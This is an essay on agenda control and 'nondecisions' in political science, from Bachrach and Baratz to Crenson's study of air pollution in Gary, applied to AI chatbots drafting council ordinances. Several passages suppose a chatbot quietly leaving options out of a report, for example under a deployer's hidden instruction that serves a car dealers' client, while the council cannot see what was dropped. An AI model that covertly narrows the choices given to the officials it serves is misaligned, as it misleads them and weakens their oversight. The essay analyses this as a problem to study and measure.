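# Measuring nondecisions and agenda control when AI systems frame the options

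## What a nondecision is

In political science, a nondecision occurs when an issue or option that someone might have decided on never reaches the point of decision. The idea comes from an early-1960s argument about who ran American cities. It is relevant to AI because AI systems now write some of the proposals that officials approve. In March 2026, the city council of Kingsland, Georgia, voted 3-0 for an ordinance on data centers. ChatGPT had written and edited most of the text, as Steven Hsieh reported in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

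The 3–0 vote is easy to study. It is harder to study the rules the ordinance could have included, or the matters the council could have taken up that evening instead. Whoever determines which issues and options reach the decision-makers, and in what form, has agenda control, even without casting a vote.

### The second face of power

In his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl looked for power in open disputes by asking whose preferences prevailed. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, colleagues at Bryn Mawr College, replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) and "Decisions and Nondecisions" (1963).

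Their argument starts with which decisions a researcher picks to study power. Dahl picked important ones that people had openly fought over. But an issue that people fight over openly has already got past whatever keeps other issues out of public life. Suppose a group has such a hold on a town's values and procedures that nothing threatening to it ever comes to a vote. It need not win any votes, and a researcher who counts victories will find it weak or miss it entirely. So power has two faces. A exercises power over B by winning an open decision, and also by building up values and practices that confine public debate to matters harmless to A.

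Suppose a town council settles forty disputes in ten years. The town's landlords take part in twelve of them and lose seven, so by a count of victories they look like an ordinary pressure group. Rent control, the one policy they fear, never comes up, because every councilor assumes that rents are none of the council's business. The count therefore misses most of what matters about the landlords. Whether they helped keep rent control off the agenda is a separate question, and critics of the concept focused on it.

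Bachrach and Baratz took their term for the mechanism behind nondecisions, "the mobilization of bias", from E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960). It means the values, rules and routines that let some conflicts into politics and keep others out. According to Baumgartner's *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, Schattschneider thought the most fundamental political conflict was the struggle over what to fight about.

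The 1963 article gives two different accounts of nondecision-making. Near the beginning, it is a practice in which someone limits decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and institutions. Near the end, it is a situation that exists whenever dominant values, accepted rules, power relations or the instruments of force, alone or together, stop a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. Only the first account requires a manipulator.

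In a nondecision, the mobilization of bias alone keeps a question from coming up. Both accounts exclude a council that votes a proposal down or votes to postpone it until spring, because that council has made a decision.

Bachrach and Baratz took their example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's 1958 study of a small town, "Springdale". The school administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled everything unanimously, and that few people in leading posts were professionals like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz concede that the administrators made a choice, but that choice did not result from anyone else's decision about their grievances. The town's leaders may have kept the bias going without being aware of it.

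The phrase "second face of power" uses "power" loosely, which is a complication for AI drafting in particular. In the 1963 article, A exercises power over B only when they are in conflict over values or a course of action, B complies, and B does so for fear that A will take away something B values more than what defiance would gain. When a sentry levels his gun and a soldier halts, the sentry has exercised power only if the soldier halted because of the gun. If the soldier halts because he believes that soldiers should obey sentries, the sentry has authority. Authority rests on B's belief that A could back the demand with reasons B would accept, and if A has no such reasons, the authority is "false". Bachrach and Baratz also distinguish manipulation, in which B does not recognize the source or the nature of the demand.

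By these tests, a chatbot that drafts an ordinance has no power over the council, because it threatens nobody and has no obvious conflict with the councilors. Manipulation is also a poor fit, because it requires someone with a demand to disguise. Authority comes closest, though possibly of the false kind. A Kingsland member praised the draft before the vote while admitting to not knowing who had put it together. The draft still determines what the councilors have in front of them. Agenda control is the more useful term here because it describes that effect without assuming a motive or a threat.

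### The definition of 1970

In *Power and Poverty* (1970), a book that drew on fieldwork in Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as "a decision that results in suppression or thwarting of a latent or ..." to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger (1971) quoted this definition in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* in order to attack it. The new definition makes a nondecision an act that someone takes at a particular time against someone else's challenge, so a researcher can at least try to identify who did it.

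The act can take several forms. The encyclopedia entry by Jordan-Zachery, *Nondecision-Making*, which summarizes the concept from the book, has these, here with a tenants' campaign for rent control as the example:

- Force: the police break up the tenants' meeting.
- The threat of sanctions: a landlord lets the organizer know that her lease is due for renewal.
- The use of norms, rules, procedures and myths, often to give a threat its weight: the chair refuses the tenants' petition because it is on the wrong form, or a councilor calls the idea un-American.
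- Anticipated reactions: the tenants expect reprisals and never make the demand.

The book's own applications of the term were broader. By Wolfinger's count, they included the seniority system and two powerful committees of the US House of Representatives, simply supporting the established political process, and both conservative appointments to Baltimore's municipal boards and liberal majorities on its task forces. They also included the warm support of the city's main business association for racial integration, on the ground that it kept middle-class and militant Black residents divided. Each example might be defensible alone, since a liberal task force, for instance, can absorb a protest without changing anything. Together they make it hard to think of anything that would not qualify, and Wolfinger complained that the decision-maker now seemed to commit a nondecision every time he won.

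Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made what looks like the opposite complaint, that the new definition was narrower than the mobilization of bias. Rules can be biased against the people in charge as well as for them, and a definition tied to the decision-maker's interests leaves out bias against them. Debnam thought the whole approach confused covert control, which someone exercises, with bias, which may serve nobody's plan.

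Both critics are right. The definition leaves out cases in which nobody acted, and it also includes too much. A council that debates rent control in public and rejects it 5-2 has thwarted a challenge, but that is power in Dahl's sense. Requiring that the challenge never reached an open decision fixes the second problem. With that requirement, the 1970 wording is the narrow sense of nondecision, and the 1963 wording, whether or not anyone is responsible, is the broad one.

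In 1974, the sociologist Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power, which shapes what people want so that no grievance forms.

### One town and its missing options

When a town's main street is jammed, the traffic is an issue, meaning a matter that someone could put to the council for a decision. It can remain an issue for years without the council taking it up. Suppose it does reach the agenda, and a planning officer writes a report proposing a one-way system, higher parking charges and a new roundabout. Those three measures are the option set, the alternatives put before whoever decides. The officer is the drafter, as a chatbot would be if it had written the report. The council is the ratifier, which can accept, amend or reject what it receives.

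The council could reasonably have considered five other measures: a bypass, a bus lane, staggered school hours, a charge for driving into the center, and closing the street to cars. These five and the three in the report make up the reference set, the eight options against which an observer judges an omission. The five that the council never saw are excluded alternatives.

The number of exclusions depends on how "reasonably" is interpreted. Someone who thinks a small town should not charge for roads will put seven measures in the reference set and find four exclusions, while a keen cyclist will put in ten and find seven in the same report. Anyone who alleges an omission should therefore list the reference set and give some reason for what is in it.

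The five measures may also be missing for different reasons. The bypass and the bus lane were dropped if the officer costed them and then struck them out. Staggered school hours were overlooked if the officer never thought of them. The road charge and the street closure were withheld if the officer thought of them but left them out, sure that the shopkeepers on the council would vote them down.

Dropping an option involves a decision, which usually leaves some evidence, such as a cost estimate, a deleted paragraph or a colleague who remembers it. Whether it is also a nondecision depends on why the option was dropped. Nothing was suppressed if the officer left out the bypass because it would have cost forty times the yearly roads budget. But if residents had been asking for the bus lane and the officer removed it to protect the parking spaces outside a relative's shop, the omission is a nondecision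 under the 1970 definition.

When an option is overlooked, nobody has decided anything, so it is not a nondecision in the narrow sense, though it may be one in the broad sense. If traffic officers' training, manuals and software all treat congestion as a matter of lanes and junctions, one officer after another will overlook school hours. That is the mobilization of bias, even though no individual is responsible. But the omission might equally be due to one officer's ignorance. An observer cannot tell which from the file, because it does not mention school hours in either case. The observer has to look at what other drafters proposed for similar towns.

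The officer withheld the option because of how the shopkeepers were expected to respond, without any message or order from the council. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction, and the Springdale schoolmen behaved the same way. The officer controls the agenda in the plain sense of choosing what goes on it, but the power seems to belong to the shopkeepers, who may not know they used it. The officer may also have misjudged them. So even proof that an option was left out does not show whose power kept it out.

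An option can be missing from a chatbot's draft in ways that resemble all of these. The model may work through the road charge in its intermediate reasoning but leave it out of the final text. It may never produce the idea. Or its training, which commonly rewards answers that human raters like, may have steered it away from proposals that people tend to dislike. This last case looks like withholding, even if nothing in the system amounts to expecting a vote.

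### What is old about AI drafting, and what may differ

Staff or consultants usually write a council's ordinances, with help from lobbyists. In Coweta County, Georgia, a developer and people affiliated with a data center project worked to influence the officials who were writing the county's data center regulations, according to DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* (2026). They included one of the state's most influential lobbyists, a local real estate agent and a vice president of the property firm CBRE. Anyone asking why a strict rule was missing from that county's draft would have known whose interests to look at first, but it is much less clear where to look when a chatbot writes the draft.

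Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that human influence over institutions may erode gradually as AI systems take over more of the work, without any seizure of power. This could happen in drafting, and it would differ from the older arrangements in at least a few ways.

A few AI models may draft for a very large number of public bodies. If ten towns employ ten drafters, each with an independent 30% chance of overlooking staggered school hours, the chance that all ten towns miss the idea is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million. If all ten rely on one source that either has the idea or lacks it, the chance is 30%. On average three towns miss it in both cases, but in the second case, whenever one town misses it, the others do too, so there is no neighbor to copy. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these cases, since a model's answers vary with the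 prompt and from one run to the next. The pattern is not wholly new, since interest groups have long circulated model bills to many legislatures at once. More than 40% of US public sector employees used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to survey figures that Transformer cites. That covers every use of the tools, so it doesn't show how many councils vote on drafts from the same model.

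An investigator can also give a model the same request twenty times and see which measures appear in the drafts, whereas the planning officer would remember writing the first report. Repeating the request works only while the same version of the model is still available, and companies often replace their models.

A conversation with a chatbot is in writing, whereas a word between a lobbyist and a county official may leave no record, but chatbot logs can be hard to get. Hsieh filed more than 150 public records requests with more than 120 local governments for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, citing legal privileges, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots. Only Kingsland's city manager handed over his whole history, 1,974 sessions. Even a complete log shows only some of the omitted options, because it includes those the model wrote and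 the user cut but not those the model never wrote.

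## The charge that nondecisions cannot be observed

Even a complete log of a drafting session, like the one Kingsland's city manager handed over, does not show which unwritten options matter. Political scientists faced the same difficulty between 1962 and 1975, when they argued, mostly in the *American Political Science Review*, over whether anyone could study nondecisions at all.

Most of the critics were pluralists, who had studied local decisions on many subjects and concluded that shifting coalitions made them. *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (Merelman, 1968) described the dispute as part of an older one. Earlier researchers had claimed that economic elites ran American towns, often based on who had a reputation for power. The pluralists objected that a reputation for power did not prove control, and asked for evidence that an elite had prevailed in actual decisions.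 Merelman called Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists" and thought they were trying to save a theory that had already been discredited.

The critics' objections fit together as one argument:

1. To show that A has power over B, a researcher must point to an event in which A got B to do something that B would not otherwise have done.
2. A nondecision is something that did not happen, so there is no event to point to.
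3. The things that did not happen in any town are unlimited in number.
4. The researcher's own values therefore settle which of them count as suppressed, and whom to blame.

Nelson Polsby made most of this case in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). He wrote that for every event there are infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, and asked which of them are significant. He would accept as significant the outcomes that a good many residents wanted and did not get. If residents pursued such goals openly, the method Dahl used in New Haven had "a reasonable chance of capturing them" (quoted in Debnam). Polsby would not accept a list that outsiders drew up without regard to what residents wanted.

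Merelman worried that nothing could refute the theory. If an elite that wins open fights is powerful, and an elite that faces no fights must have manufactured a "false consensus", then every town supports the theory of elite rule. Wolfinger added that the necessary data would be difficult or impossible to gather, and that even the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who had power. He also thought the concept unnecessary, because political scientists were already studying its useful parts, such as the effects of different forms of city government, without it.

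### Acts, and the grievances behind them

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated this objection in 1963. They granted that nobody can see a nondecision directly, but held that a researcher can discern a latent issue and the bias that suppresses it. In Springdale, the school administrators had grievances and a custom of unanimity discouraged them from speaking, though the issue never reached the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz answered the complaint that their approach required mind-reading by saying that courts also infer intent from behavior.

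They also identified when the bias is easiest to see. When people push a submerged issue into the open, as Black Southerners were then doing, defenders of the existing order are likely to use its rules and values against them directly and consciously. Researchers can observe this, but only for issues that eventually surface.

The 1970 definition went further, because it made a nondecision a kind of decision, and a decision is an event. Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, accused Debnam of contradicting himself. He had argued both that ordinary decision analysis could observe such acts and that they were non-events and so unobservable. The accusation is fair, but it does not refute his main claim. If ordinary methods can find the acts, the concept is only a reminder of where to look. The pluralists thought they hardly needed this reminder. Wolfinger (1971),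 in *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”*, knew of no researcher who denied that a study of open conflict alone misses many exercises of power. One of Dahl's three indices of power in New Haven had counted proposals that passed without opposition.

The Baltimore fieldwork gave Bachrach and Baratz a chance to show that suppression leaves observable evidence, and they did identify specific acts, such as the appointments to municipal boards. Wolfinger complained that they had too little evidence of the challenge these acts had supposedly thwarted. Bachrach and Baratz had warned that direct questioning would be of little use, since the people concerned might be unaware of what had happened, want to conceal it, or be preoccupied with defeat. They advised first studying everyone's political and social views instead, and they surveyed a sample of Baltimore residents. Yet Wolfinger found almost nothing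 from that survey in the book, no results from any study of people's views, and no account of who received the city's public benefits and who bore the burdens. He could not see how the material differed from a conventional story of political controversy.

The Baltimore study is a good answer to the charge that there is nothing to observe, but it is weak evidence that what Bachrach and Baratz observed was suppression. To show suppression, a researcher needs evidence of both an act and a grievance that the act kept down.

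### Which silences to study

Frederick Frey's *Comment* (1971) gives the best answer to the claim that non-events are unlimited. It divides the study of nonissues into two phases. The researcher first establishes, from theory or from comparison with other places, that certain people could be expected to try to influence a decision. If they did not try, the researcher then looks for the mechanism that stopped them.

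Suppose tenants have petitioned for rent control in nine of ten towns with similar rents, but the issue never comes up in the tenth. Its absence there needs explaining, unlike the absence of a proposal to dig a canal, which no town has asked for. The researcher then looks for threats from landlords or a petition rule that tenants can't meet. If the search finds neither, there is no finding of suppression. This largely answers Merelman's objection, since a claim of suppression can now fail. Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution as a nonissue relied on a comparison between cities.

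Researchers need to look for a mechanism because people can stay silent for other reasons. Wolfinger pointed to the economist Mancur Olson's argument that staying out of collective action can be rational for an individual, whose own effort will hardly change the result. So tenants who want rent control may do nothing even though nobody is stopping them.

The Springdale case is also less clear than it first looks. The Community Club there prodded the village board to act. When supporters of a measure had mobilized enough people, the board conceded to avoid facing a rival slate of candidates at the next election. The school administrators may have been right to expect defeat, but organizing sometimes worked in the same town.

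Silence also does not always favor the people at the top. In Seattle, Delbert Miller used reputations to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important issue during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have weakened unions. According to Wolfinger's summary, most of these businessmen favored the law but were afraid to say so publicly, and it lost. An investigator who assumed that the reputed elite did the silencing would have blamed the wrong people.

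The same silence can support opposite conclusions. In New Haven, Mayor Richard Lee's Citizens Action Commission did not object to his redevelopment proposals. Dahl took this as one piece of evidence that business did not dominate the program. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Wolfinger noted that in 1966 New Haven's urban renewal program, measured by federal grants, came to $790.25 per resident, against a mean of $53.51 for all cities. These figures make it hard to see Lee as timid, but business influence would also have produced a huge program if business leaders wanted redevelopment. The figures measure only the program's size, and the dispute is partly about the kinds of project Lee never proposed.

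The charge that values decide which non-events count is harder to answer, but it applies to decisions as well. Dahl chose three areas to study in New Haven: political nominations, public education and urban redevelopment. Polsby drew up criteria for choosing issues, and Andrew McFarland suggested four more, but as Wolfinger himself observed, neither gave a threshold for telling an important issue from an unimportant one. Bachrach and Baratz considered an issue important if it challenges the predominant values or the established rules of the game. That test is controversial, but it is explicit enough for readers to object to it. Wolfinger's solution was to stop worrying about selection and study policy one issue at a time, which helps explain how a town decided something but not what it left out.

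Frey's method works only where people could be expected to want something. In a note to their 1975 reply, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that their conception of "interest" was probably too narrow to analyze a polity with no dissent, open or covert. They had relied on interests as people themselves see them. If the tenants have no complaint, even in private, a researcher who says that rent control was suppressed has to decide what is good for the tenants, and the critics' fourth premise holds fully.

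### Covert control and general bias

Debnam's complaint that the concept of nondecisions mixes covert control with bias matters most when assigning responsibility for an omission. Someone exercises covert control against particular people, whereas bias may not discriminate in how it works or whom it works against. Debnam was willing to ask why a community had not acted, and he counted the inaction as a matter of power if it proved intentional.

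The distinction is easy to apply at the extremes. Suppose a chatbot drafts the report on the jammed main street and leaves out the charge for driving into the center. This is covert control if the consultants who set up the chatbot told it never to recommend charges on motorists, because one of their clients is a car dealers' association. It is bias if they gave no such instruction and the model left out the charge because the text it learned from mostly treats congestion as a matter of lanes and junctions.

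Now suppose the company that built the model trained it to avoid controversial recommendations, and road charges are controversial. The company intended the caution but never thought about road charges. Whether the omission was intentional depends on whether an intention about a class of proposals covers each proposal in the class. Debnam's test doesn't settle this, and such cases may be the usual ones with AI models, because developers set general tendencies and seldom consider particular proposals.

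According to "Two Faces of Power" (1962), a person or group has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts, whether "consciously or unconsciously". The cautious company therefore has power if its model keeps road charges out of council reports. So do the people who wrote traffic manuals, and the countless others from whose writing the model learned to treat congestion as a matter of lanes and junctions. This definition covers so many people that it doesn't help decide whom to hold responsible. The 1963 definition requires a threat, so under it no one in this case has power.

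By 1975 Bachrach and Baratz had shifted their emphasis again. They now held that in a reasonably stable polity, those who shape or reinforce the predominant norms, precedents and procedures are the main people exercising power, rather than those who make decisions or decide agendas. On that view, the model's defaults matter more than the individual draft, and the people to study are those who form the defaults.

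### Whose omission it is

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a work of philosophy, gives a more recent account of power that doesn't require fear but still requires an agent. It examines automated systems that people use to exercise power by determining what others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. For Lazar, A has power over B if A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs or desires. He accepts that social structures can be said to have power, but prefers to reserve the word for agents because other concepts describe the effects of structures well enough. General bias therefore falls outside his notion of power, as it falls outside Debnam's covert control. Unlike Debnam, he doesn't require intention.

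Lazar asks who controls a computing system. If it merely applies rules that people gave it, or if its designers or deployers effectively control what it does, it is their tool and the power is theirs. But if its behavior comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. Roughly, it very likely does if it can substantially affect people, is able to do otherwise, and is under no other agent's effective control. Lazar thinks dialogue agents such as ChatGPT and Claude are "pretty clear cases".

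The deployer, here the consultants, is responsible for a standing instruction against road charges. The developer may have made the instruction possible but did not choose it.

The developer is the better answer when the restriction comes from the product itself. Lazar's example is Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, which worked successfully on Apple and Android phones only if they used a protocol that Apple and Google had designed. That protocol could not support the manual tracing done by health workers, so the two companies had decided for everybody how to weigh privacy against public health. Lazar objects that they had no authority to do so, even if they weighed the two correctly. In that case the missing option and the reason for it were easy to see, but neither is easy to see for a council reading a chatbot's report.

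The case for calling a single omission an exercise of the model's own power is weaker than Lazar's general verdict suggests. A model that includes the road charge in six drafts out of twenty can do otherwise in one sense, but so can any random process. Counting drafts can't show whether the variation amounts to an ability to choose. The council can also easily regain effective control, because anyone there can ask the model to consider a road charge. That control is of little use, however, if the idea never occurs to anyone at the council. The case for attributing power to the model is therefore stronger when its users know less about the subject.

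"Nobody" is a reasonable answer if the omission reflects only the habits of a million authors. But once researchers show the developer that its model regularly leaves out a kind of policy, and the developer could correct this but does not, its inaction starts to look intentional, which is Debnam's condition for power. Developers would reply that they receive far more complaints than they can act on, and that leaving one alone is not suppression. That seems right for an obscure complaint about traffic, but less so for one that affects many public bodies. Lazar notes that a very small influence over each of many people can amount to significant power over all of them together, a power that a single planning officer with a blind spot never had.

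### Running the drafter again

The critics wrote about human beings, whose decisions happen once. A model's drafts are different enough to change parts of their argument.

Drafts can meet the demand for events, since each draft is an event that the software can store along with the request that produced it. Frey thought reconstructing decisions took so much time and skilled labor that a study could cover very few issues. With stored drafts, a researcher could cover hundreds, if public bodies keep and release the records. But the first premise also requires evidence that B did something B would not otherwise have done. Here B is the council, which votes once, and nobody can rerun the meeting with the road charge in the report to see whether it would have passed.

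The premise that a nondecision is not an event changes more, because an investigator can repeat the drafting and count how often an option is missing. Suppose an investigator sends the consultants' chatbot the original request 40 times with the standing instruction in place, and the road charge appears in one draft. Without the instruction, it appears in 22 of 40. That is strong evidence that the instruction kept the charge out, and it doesn't depend on anyone's candor or memory, which were the weaknesses Bachrach and Baratz saw in direct questioning. Merelman wanted a theory that could fail, and this one could, because counts of 21 and 22 would have meant that the suspicion was mistaken, or at least that the effect was too small for 40 drafts to detect.

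Investigators can use the same procedure in Frey's search for a mechanism by varying one party's contribution at a time. Removing the standing instruction tests the deployer's influence. Rewording the request tests the influence of the user, who may have asked only for ways to move cars faster. Comparing the model before and after the developer's final training tests the developer's influence, but outsiders can seldom do this without the company's help. The evidence will therefore usually be thinnest on developers, whose choices reach the most towns, and investigators should not take a lack of findings about them as a sign that they played no part.

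Investigators running these experiments need the whole conversation, because a draft that came at the end of a long exchange may depend on everything before it. The results also hold only for the system version and settings tested.

Reruns are a weaker answer to the premise that non-events are unlimited. They can show that a model sometimes proposes a measure missing from a particular draft. But a measure that never appears under any condition remains one of Polsby's infinitely many alternatives, and estimating how many of those matter is a separate problem. Reruns also cannot show whether anyone has a grievance. A visitor to Springdale could learn about the administrators' complaints by talking to them, and an investigator still has to ask the residents whether any of them wanted a road charge.

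### The reference set is still a judgement

Suppose two models each propose four measures for the jammed street. Model A proposes a bypass, a roundabout, a one-way system and higher parking charges. Model B proposes a one-way system, a bus lane, a road charge and staggered school hours. An engineer checks both lists against six ways to give cars more room: the bypass, the roundabout, the one-way system, wider junctions, new signals and an underpass. A planner checks them against six ways to reduce car trips: parking charges, a bus lane, a road charge, staggered school hours, a cycle path and a main street closed to cars.

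| Reference set | Missing from A | Missing from B |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's six | 3 | 5 |
| The planner's six | 5 | 3 |
| Both lists together, twelve | 8 | 8 |

Every count is correct, but the engineer will report that B has the narrower view and the planner will report that A does. Combining the lists produces a tie only because each model proposed four measures, all of which are on the combined list. More drafts will not settle which list to use.

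An investigator might try to avoid choosing by pooling everything that several models propose over many runs. The pool would contain foolish ideas that came up once in a thousand drafts, so someone would still have to set a cutoff. It would also miss the options that every model overlooks, which are the ones that most need finding. Frey's method suggests a comparison with similar towns, but the investigator must then decide which towns are similar. Road charges may be almost unknown among towns of the same size but a standard proposal among towns with equally narrow medieval streets.

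Debnam also complained that nondecision-making requires a precise boundary between the political and the nonpolitical. Without one, observers can disagree about whose business an option is. For example, if a separate board runs the schools, one observer will exclude staggered school hours because the council can't adopt them, and another will include them because the council could ask the board to.

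Polsby's rule, to count what residents want, has the strongest democratic justification. It would justify including the bus lane if people had asked for one. But it leaves out every measure that residents have never heard of, and a good drafter is useful partly because it suggests such measures. For these measures, the investigator has no grievance to use as evidence, which is close to the case that Bachrach and Baratz conceded.

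Debnam addressed a related difficulty, how to define intentions and effects, by advising observers to set the level of significance by stated criteria within a particular study. For reference sets, this means publishing the list and the rule behind it before counting any omissions. Bachrach and Baratz's own book failed to do this. Wolfinger noticed that its appendix on the key actors in Baltimore's antipoverty politics, by James R. Taylor, does not consider unions, political machines, civil rights groups, neighborhood organizations or the federal government's field offices, and does not explain why.

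## Crenson's study of air pollution as a nonissue

Wolfinger complained that the Baltimore book described acts of suppression with too little evidence of the grievances behind them. Matthew Crenson picked a subject on which a grievance is easy to presume, because people don't want to breathe smoke. *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) grew out of his University of Chicago dissertation, titled "Non-issues in city politics, the case of air pollution". He wanted to know why some American cities took up air pollution as an issue early while others ignored it for years. Steven Lukes summarized the study at length in *Power*, where he proposed his third dimension of power, and called it a real advance in the empirical study of power.

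### Gary and East Chicago

Gary and East Chicago are neighboring steel cities in Indiana. Lukes describes them as equally polluted, with similar populations. He presumably meant similar in composition, since the 1960 census counted about 178,000 people in Gary and 58,000 in East Chicago. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962.

Crenson pointed to two differences. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while several steel companies operated in East Chicago. Gary also had a strong party organization, and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance.

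For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue of air pollution. Crenson argued that people kept quiet because they expected U.S. Steel to object and thought the company too powerful to cross. When activists did raise it, they made no progress for years. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in, and U.S. Steel still decisively influenced the content of the ordinance.

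U.S. Steel did very little to keep air pollution from becoming an issue. One activist recalled that its executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and "pat you on the head", and thought that a fight might have accomplished something. An open refusal would at least have given the campaign an opponent to name and the council a dispute to settle. Crenson concluded that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to keep the issue down.

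This is a nondecision in the broad sense, but it is doubtful that it is one in the narrow sense, because U.S. Steel may never have decided anything about the city's smoke policy. The people who kept quiet withheld the issue, much as the planning officer withheld the road charge, and the company benefited.

Crenson compared only two cities, which differed in both company and party, so the comparison cannot establish which mattered more or whether a third difference he missed explains the delay. He therefore turned to a larger sample.

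### The survey of 51 cities

Crenson used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Staff at the National Opinion Research Center worked on the study, and in his preface Crenson credits Robert Crain with a far larger part in collecting the data than his own.

Air pollution tended to get less political attention in cities where industry had a reputation for power, and in cities where industry stayed silent about dirty air, as U.S. Steel had in Gary. Crenson's explanation was that cleaning the air imposes specific costs on a few firms, giving them a strong reason to resist, while the benefit is spread so thinly over everyone else that few people will campaign for it.

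Strong party organizations also held the issue back, because clean air does not provide the specific favors that party machines trade in. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party wanted influence with industry and could use pollution to bargain for it. Gary had both a strong party and a dominant company, so by the survey's pattern its party should have helped the issue. If the pattern holds, the company must account for more of the thirteen-year delay than the comparison of the two steel towns suggests.

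Crenson also found that some issues crowd out others. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air. Pluralists had supposed that issues rise and subside independently, but Crenson thought that activists who promote one issue may drive others away. He also found that a community that takes up one issue about collective goods, from which everybody benefits, tends to take up others. An issue can be crowded out without anyone suppressing it. A town that spends its meetings on attracting factories may never discuss smoke, even if no factory owner has an opinion about it. But a shortage of jobs could also produce both the interest in development and the silence about smoke, in which case neither causes the other.

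Lukes gives the direction of these associations but not their size. The size matters because, with a sample of 51 cities, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The finding about strong parties in cities with powerful industry is less certain than the others because it depends on only some of the 51 cities.

Crenson's inference has four steps:

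1. Residents of all these cities faced a harm that they would rather have avoided.
2. Some cities made it a political issue and others did not, and neither the level of pollution nor the make-up of the population fully explains the difference.
3. The issue did worse where industry had a reputation for power.
4. The reputation therefore kept the issue down, by discouraging the people who would have raised it.

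The fourth step follows from the third only if there is a mechanism. Like Frey, Lukes required both a reason to expect people to act and a mechanism that stopped them. The evidence from the 51 cities supports the first requirement, and the Gary case supplies the mechanism.

The comparison also helps with a dilemma that Wolfinger had posed. When people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which. In Crenson's study, similar people did demand clean air in cities where industry had less of a reputation for power, which is evidence that the theory is right about their interests.

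### Jobs, reputation and the order of events

Gary's residents may have preferred their jobs to clean air. Lukes's praise for the study assumes that pollution control did not have to mean unemployment, but many people in mill towns thought it did. In Donora, Pennsylvania, the steel and zinc works employed about 5,000 of the 13,000 inhabitants. *Remembering the Deadly Donora Smog*, in In These Times, reports that after the deadly smog of 1948 some residents would not admit that the mills had played any part in it, because they feared the mills would close. In *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, Edward Greer (1974) described a tacit fear in Gary's city hall that pressure over water pollution might drive U.S. Steel away. He thought the fear had some basis, since the cost of pollution controls often influenced decisions to phase out older mills.

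One reply is that East Chicago also had steel mills to lose but acted thirteen years earlier. However, East Chicago had several steel companies, so it had less to fear from any one of them leaving. Dependence on one employer probably also contributed to that employer's reputation, so the objection and Crenson's explanation overlap. They differ over whether U.S. Steel would really have left. If it would have, silence was a rational choice between bad options, and if not, Gary put up with the smoke unnecessarily. In 1974, twelve years after the ordinance, Greer described the Gary Works as the country's largest integrated steel complex, so the ordinance did not drive the company out. A stricter one might have, but U.S. Steel influenced the ordinance's content, so that was never tested.

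Reputation was also the evidence that pluralists had rejected in earlier studies of town elites. But Crenson treated it as a cause, not as proof of control. In his explanation, officials hold back because of what they believe about industry, and asking leaders about their beliefs is a reasonable way to measure them.

Interviews about reputation are weaker evidence of where the belief came from. Carl Weigand, an air pollution control official in the same region, said in 1969 that sometimes a company had only to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move. Pollution rules would then go unenforced, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"*. Such a call is an act and an implied threat, but it may leave no record. If Gary's officials received such calls, Crenson was right that U.S. Steel had power but wrong that this power did not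 rest on acts.

A single round of interviews also cannot show which came first, industry's reputation for power or the failure of clean-air campaigns. Leaders in a city where several campaigns have failed may conclude that industry must be powerful, and the survey would then show the same association with cause and effect reversed. In Gary, U.S. Steel's dominance came long before any campaign against its smoke, since the city did not exist until the company began building there in 1906. Establishing the order in the other cities would require similar histories or repeated measurements. In *Pollution and the public*, Buchanan (2022) estimated a dynamic model of public opinion, policy and air pollution in 319 American localities, a design better suited to establishing which change comes first. But his three key variables do not include industry's reputation, so he did not test Crenson's claim.

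Finally, the pollution itself may have differed. Crenson showed that differences in pollution could not be the sole explanation, but they could still be part of it. *Community Concern for Pollution* (Cutter, 1981) found that measured pollution influenced how concerned people were in 22 Chicago-area communities, and that predicting concern took both social and environmental measures. Any comparison of silent and vocal cities therefore has to account for pollution levels. Cutter also found high concern among minorities and the poor, which counts against the idea that only well-off suburbs care about clean air. But her findings came a decade after Crenson's book, so they are little evidence of attitudes in 1949.

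An accurate measure of pollution can mislead if it doesn't capture what residents were exposed to. Greer explains that U.S. Steel's engineers placed the intake for Gary's waterworks three miles out in Lake Michigan. The prevailing currents carried the mill's discharge away from the intake and, three or four days later, into Chicago's water system. Gary's silence about water would have astonished an observer who counted the tons of waste leaving the mill, but it would have been much less surprising to one who tested the tap water, which was unpalatable but relatively safe.

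### Later studies of silent towns

Greer's article also extends Crenson's work on Gary in the most detail among these sources. Water pollution had never been a public issue in Gary until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967. Hatcher proposed a local ordinance and a new agency to administer it, but nothing came of either after he won.

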